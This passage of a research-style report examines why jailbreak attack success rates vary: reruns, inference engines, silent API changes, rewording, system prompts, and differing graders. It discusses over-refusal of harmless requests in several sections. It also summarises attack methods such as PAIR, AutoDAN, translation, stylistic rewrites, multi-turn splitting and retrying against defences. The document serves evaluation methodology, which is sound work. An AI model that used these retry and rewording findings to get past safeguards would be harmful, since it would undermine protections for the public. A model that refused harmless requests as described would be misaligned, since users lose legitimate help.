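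Even this much disagreement about individual requests can leave the overall rate almost unchanged. If a fifth of Larsen's 876 requests had a 50% chance of success on each run and the rest never changed, the formula above gives a scatter of only 0.8 points between reruns. With 50 requests and the same proportions, the scatter would be 3.2 points. Changes in individual results therefore matter much more to a developer who cares about a particular request than to someone comparing overall rates on a large test.

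The flips were also concentrated in certain topics. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword afterwards, so these categories are rough. Still, the pattern makes sense, because reproducing a song lyric is less obviously harmful than encouraging self-harm.

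As with the coding agents, many requests seem either to work readily or not to work at all. Of 3,504 model-request pairs, only 454 produced full compliance at least once in 20 responses. Among those 454, the median pair needed an expected two attempts. But 20 responses will usually miss a request whose success probability is well below 5%, so an attacker who kept trying would find more than 454.

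Some of the flips came from the grader. Larsen graded responses with Claude 3.5 Haiku at its default temperature. Among requests for which all five responses at temperature zero were exactly identical, the grader still gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 requests to Llama and 9 of 154 to Qwen 2.5. The grader therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero. When Larsen kept only responses on which Claude and a second grader agreed, the share of flipping requests fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This drop is only a rough measure of the grader's share, because borderline responses are harder to grade and also more likely when the model's own behavior varies.

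Larsen used plain requests, and attack prompts could behave differently. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) report repeated trials of attack prompts in an appendix to *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They applied 33 kinds of attack to 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open models, ten times each at temperature 0.6. A language model scored every response from 0 (harmless or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

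For most prompts, all ten responses got the same score. But for nearly one prompt in five, the scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1, and for about a quarter they differed by at least 0.75. One refusal and one fully harmful answer produce the maximum gap, so a prompt that succeeds once in ten attempts can have the same gap as one that succeeds five times. The gaps could also reflect differences in the responses, in the grading, or in both. Still, they show that a single response is a poor guide to what an attack prompt can produce, which is why Angell and colleagues used ten per prompt.

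### Randomness in the defence

A product's safeguards can also make an attack's result vary by chance. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied SAGE in *Depth, Not Breadth*. This defence tells the target model to assess each request before answering it. The model generates this assessment by random sampling, as it does all its text, so an attacker who tries again also gets a new safety decision.

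Zhang and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B behind SAGE, each one 100 times in the same encoded form. About 4.7% of the attempts succeeded, but 67% of the requests succeeded at least once. If every request had the same 4.7% chance on each attempt, 99% of them would have succeeded at least once, so some requests were much harder than others. The researchers later corrected a mistake in their encoding and measured the share of successful requests twice more, getting 61% and 59%.

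They also compared SAGE with a separate classifier that screens requests for another model, Gemma 2 9B. SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and the classifier stopped 95.6%. But when each request was tried 100 times, SAGE let 12 requests through at least once and the classifier let through 10. The classifier's failures were probably concentrated on a few requests, like model B's, while SAGE's were rare and scattered. A tester who reported only the average per attempt would have wrongly concluded that SAGE was far better against a persistent attacker.

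A retry counts as a new attempt only if something about it can vary. In an early version of their experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the prompt and seed fixed at temperature zero, so their 100 "attempts" were essentially one attempt copied 100 times, and formulas for independent attempts did not apply. They recommend routinely counting the distinct responses to each request. A low count does not always indicate this problem, since some defences return the same standard refusal every time.

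### The same model on different software

The copies in that early experiment still differed slightly, because temperature zero does not guarantee identical text in practice. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that a server processes requests in batches, so other people's requests can affect these calculations. The server may also send two identical requests to different hardware. If two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the response may then differ too.

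Models differ greatly in how often they repeat a response exactly at temperature zero. In Larsen's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B returned five identical responses for 73.4% of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two commercial models ten times each, also at temperature zero. The responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, responses with different wording often receive the same label. Qwen's responses varied for most requests at temperature zero, but the label changed for only 9.2% of all its requests.

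Success rates differ more when a tester runs the model on different software. An inference engine is the program that loads a trained model and generates its responses. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same models on five popular engines and a reference program, using the same hardware and prompts and a temperature of zero. On JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, the success rate for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B varied by 8.9 points across engines, while Llama 3.1 8B was consistently robust.

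Reruns on one engine would not have revealed this. On vLLM, one of the five engines, DeepSeek's rate was 51.8% and varied by only about one percentage point over 12 seeds. A tester using only vLLM would have had good reason to call that result repeatable, but a tester running the same model on another engine could have found a noticeably different rate that also seemed repeatable. As Pape and colleagues point out, repeated runs can measure variation within an engine but cannot remove a systematic difference between engines.

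Pape and colleagues traced the causes on ordinary tests of mathematics and science, where the choice of engine changed scores by up to 16.6 points. The largest effects came from hidden default settings. One engine, Ollama, added an extra token at the start of the prompt and applied a penalty of 1.1 to repeated words. Nguyen and colleagues used the same penalty when they sampled Llama 2. Removing it raised DeepSeek's mathematics score by 11.67 points. After correcting such defaults, Pape and colleagues still found differences of several points in some settings, caused by rounding and by shortcuts that make engines faster. They did not repeat this analysis for the jailbreak test, so the cause of the 8.9-point difference there is less certain.

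Rankings were more stable. In 19 of 20 combinations of an engine and an ordinary benchmark, the models ranked in the same order as on the reference program. The exception involved two models with similar scores. Rankings by attack success rate may well be as stable, but the JailbreakBench results can't test this because they cover only two models, which were about 50 points apart on vLLM.

Testers can easily correct default settings once they know about them, but researchers often don't report which engine they used. Pape and colleagues looked at major conference papers whose authors had run open models themselves. Of the 2,257 that shared no code, only 36% named the engine.

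### Changes behind an interface

People who test a commercial model usually can't choose the engine. They send prompts to the company's servers through an API, and the company may change the model, its instructions or the hardware without telling anyone. A rerun a month later may therefore test a different system under the same name.

Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap way to detect such changes. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the probabilities that the API returns for the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers look for a lasting shift in their averages. In tests on open models, the method could detect a single additional training step.

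They monitored 189 API endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven of the ten providers. Of these, 34 affected open models, which many researchers choose because anyone can download a fixed copy. They found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Over the total time the endpoints were monitored, the average was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year.

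The providers did not confirm any of the detected changes. Two of the providers that Chauvin and colleagues contacted replied that they couldn't share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly. The method also can't distinguish new hardware from a new model, and a shift in the probabilities after the letter "x" doesn't necessarily affect refusals. The study therefore shows that the system under test can change without notice, but not how often those changes affect its attack success rate.

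Sometimes a provider replaces the model entirely. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, describes how Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. The company had announced the switch publicly, but a script that still requested the old model would have tested the new one. Anyone who compares results from different months needs to record the dates and, where possible, check that the model is still the same.

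### Precision without validity

When a rerun repeats the same test, a tester can reduce the noise by averaging more runs. This divides the scatter by the square root of the number of runs, so nine runs of model A would narrow it from 3 points to 1. Averaging does not remove errors that recur in every run. For instance, a grader at temperature zero gives the same verdict on the same response every time, even when that verdict is wrong.

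*SafeStart* examines a way to save computing power in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their internal sub-networks, or experts, for each token. When the number of active experts fell from eight to two, the success rate for plain requests, as judged by Llama Guard 3, rose from 1.27% to 31.57%. 147 requests went from failure to success and 4 went the other way, a split with a probability of about 1 in 10^38 by chance. Rerunning the unchanged model had changed only one result in each direction.

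But the same change produced a rise of only 1.48 points under another common grader, the HarmBench classifier. *SafeStart* also classed 67 of the 147 newly flagged responses as degenerate, meaning repetitive or garbled. More reruns would make the estimates of both increases more precise, but someone would still have to read the responses to tell whether the model had become more willing to help with harm or had mostly stopped making sense.

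## Experiments that change the wording or the setting

People who want the same thing from a model rarely word their requests identically, and the product they use usually adds its own instructions. Rerunning the same text doesn't test the effect of these differences, so several research teams have reworded the same request, or changed what surrounds it without changing the wording.

### Twenty-five versions of a refused request

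Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, started with 66 requests that GPT-4.1 had refused and 65 that GPT-4o had refused. Many asked for malicious software or for text to go with it. Despite the paper's title, NIST would class the prompts as jailbreaks, because they come from the system's own user. Each request had 25 variants, some of which gave the model a role or made the request hypothetical. Heverin read each response and coded it as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

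GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the variants and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. But each request had 25 variants, and at least one of them produced partial or full compliance for 27.7% of the requests to GPT-4o and 31.8% of those to GPT-4.1. The 71 variants that succeeded on GPT-4o came from 18 requests, about four each. If every variant had had the same 4.4% chance of success, about 67% of the requests to GPT-4o would have succeeded at least once, instead of 27.7%.

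When Heverin reworded requests, success depended more on the content requested than on the kind of rewording. Requests for ransomware text, such as ransom notes, succeeded in 16% of variants on GPT-4o and 24% on GPT-4.1, while requests for malware code never succeeded on either model. The association between the kind of rewording and success was weak, below 0.09 on a scale where 1 is a perfect association.

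Some of these flips may have nothing to do with wording. Heverin chose only requests that the models had already refused, so any random variation would show up as a success, and doesn't report sending the original requests another 25 times for comparison. Many labels also changed when Larsen sent other models identical text. Some variants also asked for less than the original, such as a high-level description. A model that refuses to write a program but explains in general what such programs do may not have changed its decision.

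*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) largely avoids both problems. It tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, by sampling eight responses to each of 647 requests at three levels of bluntness. The share of requests with at least one success rose from 1.9% in the bluntest wording to 52.6% in the most indirect. For 86% of the requests that succeeded only in a less blunt wording, two graders both found an answer that was harmful by the standard of the original request.

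### Harmless requests that models refuse

A change of wording can also make a model refuse a harmless request. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) tested for this mistake in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* They took 2,000 prompts from public collections of requests that look risky but aren't, and generated five paraphrases of each. They used automatic filters to check that the paraphrases kept the meaning and were harmless. They sent about 10,000 prompts, each wrapped in a standard safety instruction, to nine models at temperature zero.

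The models refused from 1.9% (Qwen 2.5 7B) to 62.2% (Llama 2 13B) of these prompts. Many of the results in earlier sections come from Llama 2, and some of its resistance to plain harmful requests may come from a general tendency to refuse.

Anonto and colleagues also tested whether a model that refuses one version of a request accepts another. For each refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. They calculated a score from differences in how the model represents the words, the probability it assigns to each one, and how predictable the whole text is to the model. They classed a refusal as severely confused if its score was at least 0.75. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused nearly the same share of prompts, 4.65% and 4.66%, but 40.9% of Mistral's refusals were severely confused, compared with only 0.4% of Qwen's.

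The comparison shows that two models with the same refusal rate can differ considerably in which prompts they refuse. The percentages do not measure how often either model accepts one paraphrase of a request and refuses another, because a refused prompt always has five nearest accepted prompts, even if the model refused every real paraphrase of it and those five are requests for something else.

On Mistral 7B, the confused refusals were most common among paraphrases that shared many words with the original prompt, at around 60%. The rate was about 28% among risky-looking paraphrases that shared few words. Anonto and colleagues attribute the difference to risk, but low-risk paraphrases with equally few shared words had almost the same rate, 27%. Each group contained only about 11 to 32 refusals, so there isn't much support for either risk or word overlap as the explanation.

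### New styles and structures

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) moved much further from the original wording. It used a language model to rewrite harmful requests from a public safety test in five styles, including theological debate, bureaucratic prose and stream of consciousness. Across 31 models, the original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55% of the time, ranging from 36.8% to 64.7% depending on the style.

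The models differed more than the styles did. With all the styles combined, the success rate was 9.2% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81.0% on Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A test with only plain requests would have missed much of this difference. When the requests were rewritten, the rate rose by 14 points to 16.7% for Anthropic's models and by 72.5 points to 74.1% for the one model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The plain-request rates were therefore about 3% for Anthropic and 2% for Moonshot, which would have given a customer no reason to prefer Anthropic.

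Each rewritten prompt changed the style but also gave the model a scholarly task, such as interpreting the text. The task may have contributed as much as the style to the harmful answers.

In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) compared the same content in one message and split across several, or in one image and split across several. They call a model safe across such a change only if a safe response to one version guarantees a safe response to the other. This standard is very strict, because a model that samples its responses can fail it even when the two versions are identical.

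Across their eight text models, all from 2024 or earlier, attacks in a single message and attacks over several messages had similar average success rates, 21.0% and 24.1%. But the two kinds often succeeded on different requests. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only over several messages and 8.3% worked only in a single message. Chance alone would also produce cases where only one kind works, but about equally many in each direction, so the imbalance suggests a real difference. However, the sample for this model was small, and its success rates had standard errors of 3 to 7 points.

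The direction of the effect also depended on the model. When Broomfield and colleagues split a single image into several, the success rate rose from 0% to 25% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell from 72% to 30% on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The gap between the two models shrank from 72 points to 5. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports increases of up to 44.8% with six-turn conversations in the five categories of harm where single prompts had worked least often. Some increase was likely by chance, because these categories were selected for their low success rates.

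### What comes before the request

A deployed model usually reads other text before the user's request. The product's developer often writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions that might tell it to act as a tutor or keep its answers short. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, call the condition that this earlier text puts the model in an "operational state". Earlier messages in a conversation can also set a state, but their experiments change only the system prompt. They write the attack success rate as ASR(m, a, s), for a model m, an attack a and a state s, and point out that most jailbreak tests use only one state, in which the model has no system prompt.

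They tested seven open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For each model, they prepared attack prompts for 50 harmful requests without a system prompt. They then sent the same attack prompts under five system prompts, each describing a personality, such as an anxious or a conscientious person, without mentioning safety. The three attacks were PAIR, AutoDAN, which evolves prompts written by people, and LAA, which uses the model's token probabilities to search for text to add. They set the temperature to zero. The table shows the four combinations of model and attack whose success rates changed most.

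| Model and attack | No system prompt | Lowest rate with a personality | Highest rate with a personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, LAA | 2% | 10% | 58% |
| Llama 2 13B, LAA | 14% | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LAA | 90% | 38% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AutoDAN | 54% | 2% | 58% |

The other 17 combinations were much steadier, varying by at most 16 points over the six states. The median range for all 21 was 10 points, or five requests out of 50. Park and colleagues stress that at least one personality raised the rate in 18 of the 21 combinations. But they compare the highest of five results with a single baseline, so some increase is likely even if the personalities have no consistent effect. Harmful requests without an attack never succeeded in any state.

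The largest shift, on Llama 2 7B, appeared in only one of three public collections of requests. In a larger test of 520 requests from that collection, up from 50, the conscientious personality still raised the rate from 1.5% to 53.9%. On the other two collections, the rate was 0% in all six states. Those two were scored with a simpler grader that looks for refusal phrases, but the grader probably doesn't explain the difference, because it showed nearly the same jump on the original 50 requests. The shifts on Llama 3.1 8B under LAA appeared on all three collections.

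The system prompt also changed how models ranked. Under LAA with no system prompt, Llama 2 7B looked safer than the 13B version, with success rates of 2% and 14%. With the conscientious personality, the 7B model's rate was 58%, while the 13B model's was still 14%. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had rates of 88% and 90% without a system prompt, but were 42 points apart with the extraverted personality.

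System prompts that don't describe a personality can also change the success rate. Park and colleagues took 15 job-like system prompts from a public collection, such as a data analyst and an English tutor, and ran LAA on Llama 2 again. On the 7B model, all 15 raised the success rate, from 2% to between 10% and 86%. On the 13B model, where the baseline was 14%, the rates ranged from 4% for a performance engineer to 64% for a philosophy tutor.

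They also paraphrased each personality description ten times and tested the versions on the 13B model. The personality described accounted for about 74% of the variation in success rates, so the meaning of the system prompt mattered more than its exact wording. Wording still had some effect, since the average success rate over the paraphrases was 6 to 17 points higher than the rate for the original description in all five cases.

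On Llama 2 7B, temperature changed the effect of the system prompt differently for each attack. Under LAA, the success rates for the six system prompt states were furthest apart at temperature zero and converged as the temperature rose. The rate without a system prompt rose from 2% at temperature zero to 20% at 1.0. Under AutoDAN, the rates started close together and spread apart. PAIR showed no clear pattern, and its rates stayed at or below 18%. A tester therefore can't measure the effect of a system prompt at one temperature and apply it as a fixed correction at another.

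### Willingness to refuse and ability to discriminate

A new system prompt may lower the attack success rate because the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, or only because it refuses more requests of every kind. The rate can't show which explanation is right, because testers calculate it only from harmful requests.

Signal-detection theory separates these two explanations. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, it describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Here the signal is a harmful request and the report is a refusal. The ability to discriminate, d′, is the distance between the typical evidence from harmful requests and from harmless ones, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a lower c means a greater willingness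 to refuse. If H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

Suppose a chatbot receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and every harmful request it doesn't refuse counts as a successful attack.

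| Chatbot | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Attack success rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84 | 16 | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| With a stricter system prompt | 93 | 31 | 7% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| After better training | 93 | 7 | 7% | 3.0 | 0 |

The stricter prompt and the better training produce the same attack success rate. But the prompt does so by making the chatbot refuse nearly twice as many harmless requests, without making it any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

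Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied these formulas to 13 models under 72 system prompts. The prompts varied in level of detail, of which there were three, and belonged to eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Ten open models received 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests under each system prompt, without any attack.

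The prompt family mainly changed the models' willingness to refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth report effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors. Prompt family had an effect size of 0.286 for c and 0.080 for d′. More detailed instructions also made the models refuse more readily, but had no significant effect on d′.

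All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that prioritised refusing than under prompts that prioritised answering. The average c was 0.302 for the refusal prompts and 0.553 for the answering prompts. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the average, that difference in c raises refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%.

Discrimination also changed somewhat, with an average d′ of 2.46 for the answering prompts and 2.25 for prompts that told the model to rely on sufficient evidence. This difference of 0.21 shifted refusal rates less than the change of 0.25 in c did. Because d′ measures the gap between two refusal rates, a change in d′ shifts each rate by only half as much on the bell-curve scale, while a change in c shifts both by the full amount.

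This makes discrimination a better candidate than willingness for a property that stays the same when the system prompt changes, but its advantage is smaller than the paper's title suggests. The choice of model had a partial eta squared of 0.914 for discrimination (d′) and 0.942 for willingness (c). System prompts changed a model's willingness to refuse more easily than its discrimination, but willingness still distinguished the models at least as well.

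Discrimination also depends on the requests. When Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated the analysis with only 28 requests, the values of d′ changed, but prompt family still affected c more than d′. The three leading commercial models received only 28 to 30 of the requests in this analysis, so their scores are too uncertain to rank them (for example, 3.14 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.88 for Claude Opus 5.5).

An attack can also fail without the model refusing. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested language models inside research software. In one of these systems, DrugAgent, the models explicitly refused an average of 8.7% of harmful requests, yet only 1.3% of the attacks succeeded. A model can have a poor d′ because it handles harmful requests in another way, such as offering a safe alternative, which Gupta and Tanwisuth count as not refusing.

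The biggest gap in the evidence is that their experiment included no jailbreaks. Many attacks disguise a harmful request as a harmless one, which should directly reduce discrimination. The humanities rewrites may have done this, but Galisai and colleagues tested only harmful requests, so we can't tell. If models also refused fewer harmless requests in the same styles, then part of the rise in success came from models being less willing to refuse overall. d′ is a promising measure of how a model handles plain requests, but we won't know how stable it is against an adversary until someone compares harmful and harmless requests under attack.

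### When a paraphrase is an attack

One could object that most of this variation isn't measurement error. Attackers choose their own words, so a paraphrase that produces a harmful answer is a successful attack and shows a real weakness in the model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* makes a related distinction between refusing particular formulations and reliably avoiding the harm. On that view, a low success rate is evidence that a model reliably avoids the harm only to the extent that the rate stays low for rewordings and new kinds of attack.

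The objection seems right about the Gemma result, where softer wording led to answers that were harmful by the standard of the original request. It is less convincing where the new wording asked for something milder, or where the original might also have succeeded if sent again. It doesn't apply when a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, because those refusals don't help an attacker.

Even where sensitivity to wording is a real weakness, a test with one wording measures it badly. Heverin selected requests whose original wording failed against GPT-4o, so the success rate for those wordings is 0%. An average variant succeeded 4.4% of the time, and someone who tried all 25 versions would have succeeded on 27.7% of the requests. These figures describe different attackers, so it is a mistake to report the rate for one wording as if it covered a person who keeps rephrasing.

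An attacker often can't choose the system prompt, unlike the wording of a request. If a company's chatbot always runs with the same system prompt, the success rate under that prompt is the one that matters, and a large shift under an anxious personality that the company never uses doesn't matter. But the usual test, with no system prompt, may not describe that chatbot either. On Llama 2 13B, the same attack prompts succeeded 14% of the time without a system prompt and 64% of the time when the system prompt made the model a philosophy tutor.

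## Experiments that change the grader

Researchers can also save a model's responses and grade them with several different graders. Any difference in the attack success rate then comes from the grading alone.

### What each kind of grader counts as a success

The simplest automatic grader searches each response for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every response without one as a success for the attacker. It therefore counts nonsense and fluent answers to other questions as successes too.

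A trained classifier is a language model trained on labelled examples to give a verdict. The HarmBench classifier, built on Llama 2 13B, reads both the request and the response and decides whether the response is an instance of the requested behaviour. A prompted model is a general-purpose language model that follows written grading instructions, which a tester can rewrite at any time. Human graders also follow instructions, and researchers usually treat human verdicts as the standard for checking the other graders.

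Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to make graders count only answers that would be useful to an attacker. They had attempted to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43% of the time on GPT-4, and found that the responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their grader, StrongREJECT, prompts a language model to decide whether the response is a refusal and to rate how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

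score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A response rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness gets (0.75 + 1) / 2, or 0.875. A refusal gets zero, and so does a response that is as vague and unconvincing as possible. To turn these scores into an attack success rate, a tester also has to choose a cutoff, often 0.5.

Souly and colleagues paid people to rate 1,361 responses to 17 kinds of attack and compared several graders with the median of five ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, matching refusal phrases overstated the average score by 0.48, while StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier each overstated it by about 0.01. Phrase matching also tended to rank the attacks backwards. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT. One reason was that attacks that stopped a model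 from refusing often also made its answers less useful.

### How grading errors change the rate

Suppose a tester draws one response per request, and let a be the true rate, the share of responses that really are successes under the tester's definition. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of true successes that the grader marks as successes. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of true failures that it marks as successes. Out of 100 responses, 100 × a are true successes, and the grader marks TPR × 100 × a of them. The other 100 × (1 − a) are true failures, and it wrongly marks FPR × 100 × (1 − a) of those. Adding the two and dividing by 100 gives

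expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this equation to show that a grader can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look safer. In their example, both models have a true rate of 50%.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| True rate, a | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| FPR | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Share of responses graded correctly | 80% | 80% |
| Expected attack success rate | 60% | 46% |

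The grader is generous with model X's responses and strict with model Y's, which creates a 14-point gap between two equally vulnerable models. Something similar has happened in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two graders often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

A tester who knows both error rates can solve the equation for a:

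a = (rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For model X this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), and for model Y (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16). Both equal 0.50, as expected.

The correction needs separate error rates for each model, and for each attack if the errors differ between attacks. A tester who used the average of the two models' error rates, 0.83 and 0.23, would get corrected rates of 62% for X and 38% for Y, widening the false gap from 14 points to 23. People also have to label responses to estimate these error rates, and small samples make the estimates imprecise. If the tester measures X's FPR on only 50 true failures, the estimate has a standard error of about 6.5 points, which alone adds about 5 points of uncertainty to the corrected rate. If TPR and FPR are close, the division magnifies every error, and if they are equal, the grader's marks contain no information about the true rate.

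The equation also covers only one attempt per request, but false positives add up over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a grader with an FPR of 1% would count 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 independent attempts each, even if every attempt failed. Checking a grader on single responses therefore doesn't show how well it works on the best of 50.

### Twelve wordings of the same instructions

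Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the grading model fixed and changed only its instructions. Zhang sent the 400 requests of HarmBench, a public test set, to six models at temperature zero and saved one response per request from each model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded every response under 12 versions of the instructions. All 12 defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. Six versions told the grader to assess each claim in the response separately, and six asked for one overall verdict. Half of each group also told the grader that it was an experienced safety expert. Zhang wrote each of the four combinations in three wordings that were supposed to mean the same thing.

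| Model tested | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 |

(The differences come from unrounded rates.)

Most of the variation came from wordings that were supposed to be equivalent. Within a single combination, changing the wording moved DeepSeek's rate by up to 20.1 points. The third wording gave the highest rate in almost every case. Zhang suggests that phrases like "seasoned content safety specialist" made the grader stricter than other descriptions of an expert did. That can't be the whole explanation, because the third wording also gave higher rates in versions that described no expert.

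The ranking of the models changed less than the rates. On average, the rankings under two different wordings had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. DeepSeek had the highest rate under all 12 wordings, and MiniMax had the lowest, though it tied with GPT-4.1 once. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under some wordings and a lower rate under others. Zhang repeatedly redrew the set of requests to test how stable each ordering was. The order of GLM-5 and Claude depended on the wording in 83.6% of these redraws, while DeepSeek's place at the top was almost never in doubt. Zhang describes MiniMax's place at the bottom as equally secure, but the paper's figures show that the order of MiniMax and GPT-4.1 depended on the wording in 51.5% of redraws.

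Much of the variation came from requests for copyrighted text, where the rate varied by 39.6 points across the wordings. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. Copyright made up a quarter of the requests, so it alone could shift the overall rate by about 10 points, and the average rate for the six models varied by about 12. Larsen's reruns, described earlier, were also least stable on copyright. The finding is therefore a serious problem for tests that include many disputed requests. It is probably a smaller problem for a test of help with chemical weapons, for example, though Zhang had only 56 chemical and biological requests.

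Zhang collected no human labels, so nobody can tell from this experiment which wording was the most accurate, or whether the lower rates were closer to the truth.

### Eight attacks under three graders

Nguyen and colleagues ran their eight attacks on three open models, with 50 requests per model, and applied three graders: a list of refusal phrases, the classifier from the 2023 settings attack, and a Qwen3 model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. The table gives each attack's success rate over the 150 cases.

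| Kind of attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Prompted Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Rewriting by a second model (PAIR) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Fictional scene | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Search for added characters | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Evolved prompts (AutoDAN) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
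| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful examples in the prompt | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

Translation is the best attack under the first two graders and the worst under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 translation responses that a scoring model had selected from one target, Vicuna, and found that 31 translated the request back into English without answering it. Such responses contain no refusal phrase and many harmful-sounding words.

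The graders differ in more than strictness. The trained classifier counts far more successes than Qwen3 for the translation attack, but none for the fictional-scene attack. Without labels for individual responses, it isn't clear how much of this disagreement comes from grading errors and how much from different criteria for success. Qwen3 also helped write the prompts for the persuasion attack, which ranked first under its grading, so that result is not fully independent. However, it also helped with PAIR, which ranked sixth under its grading.

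Changing the grader changed the order of the attacks but not the order of the three target models. Averaged over the eight attacks, Llama 2 had the lowest success rate under every grader, followed by Qwen3-8B and then Vicuna. Three models are too few to generalise from, but this result shows that a grader can be useless for ranking attacks and still rank models plausibly.

The effect of changing the grader also depends on how many attempts are allowed. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated plain requests to Llama 2, as described earlier, the success rate was 50% under the Qwen3 grader but 100% under phrase matching, because every request had produced at least one response without a listed phrase. Some of the extra "successes" were incoherent text that included words from the request.

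### Two graders that rank models differently

The ranking of models can also change with the grader. *MultiBreak*, the test of multi-turn conversations, used Llama Guard and a prompted GPT model as graders. Its researchers also had people label a sample of responses from each target model. The last two columns of the table show how often each grader agreed with the human labels.

| Target model | Rate by Llama Guard | Rate by GPT grader | Llama Guard agrees with people | GPT grader agrees with people |
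|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B | 83.3% | 26.6% | 77.2% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.1% | 48.0% | 79.2% | 14.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.8% | 80.4% | 79.2% | 91.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 63.0% | 92.6% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.7% | 69.6% | 77.9% | 88.6% |

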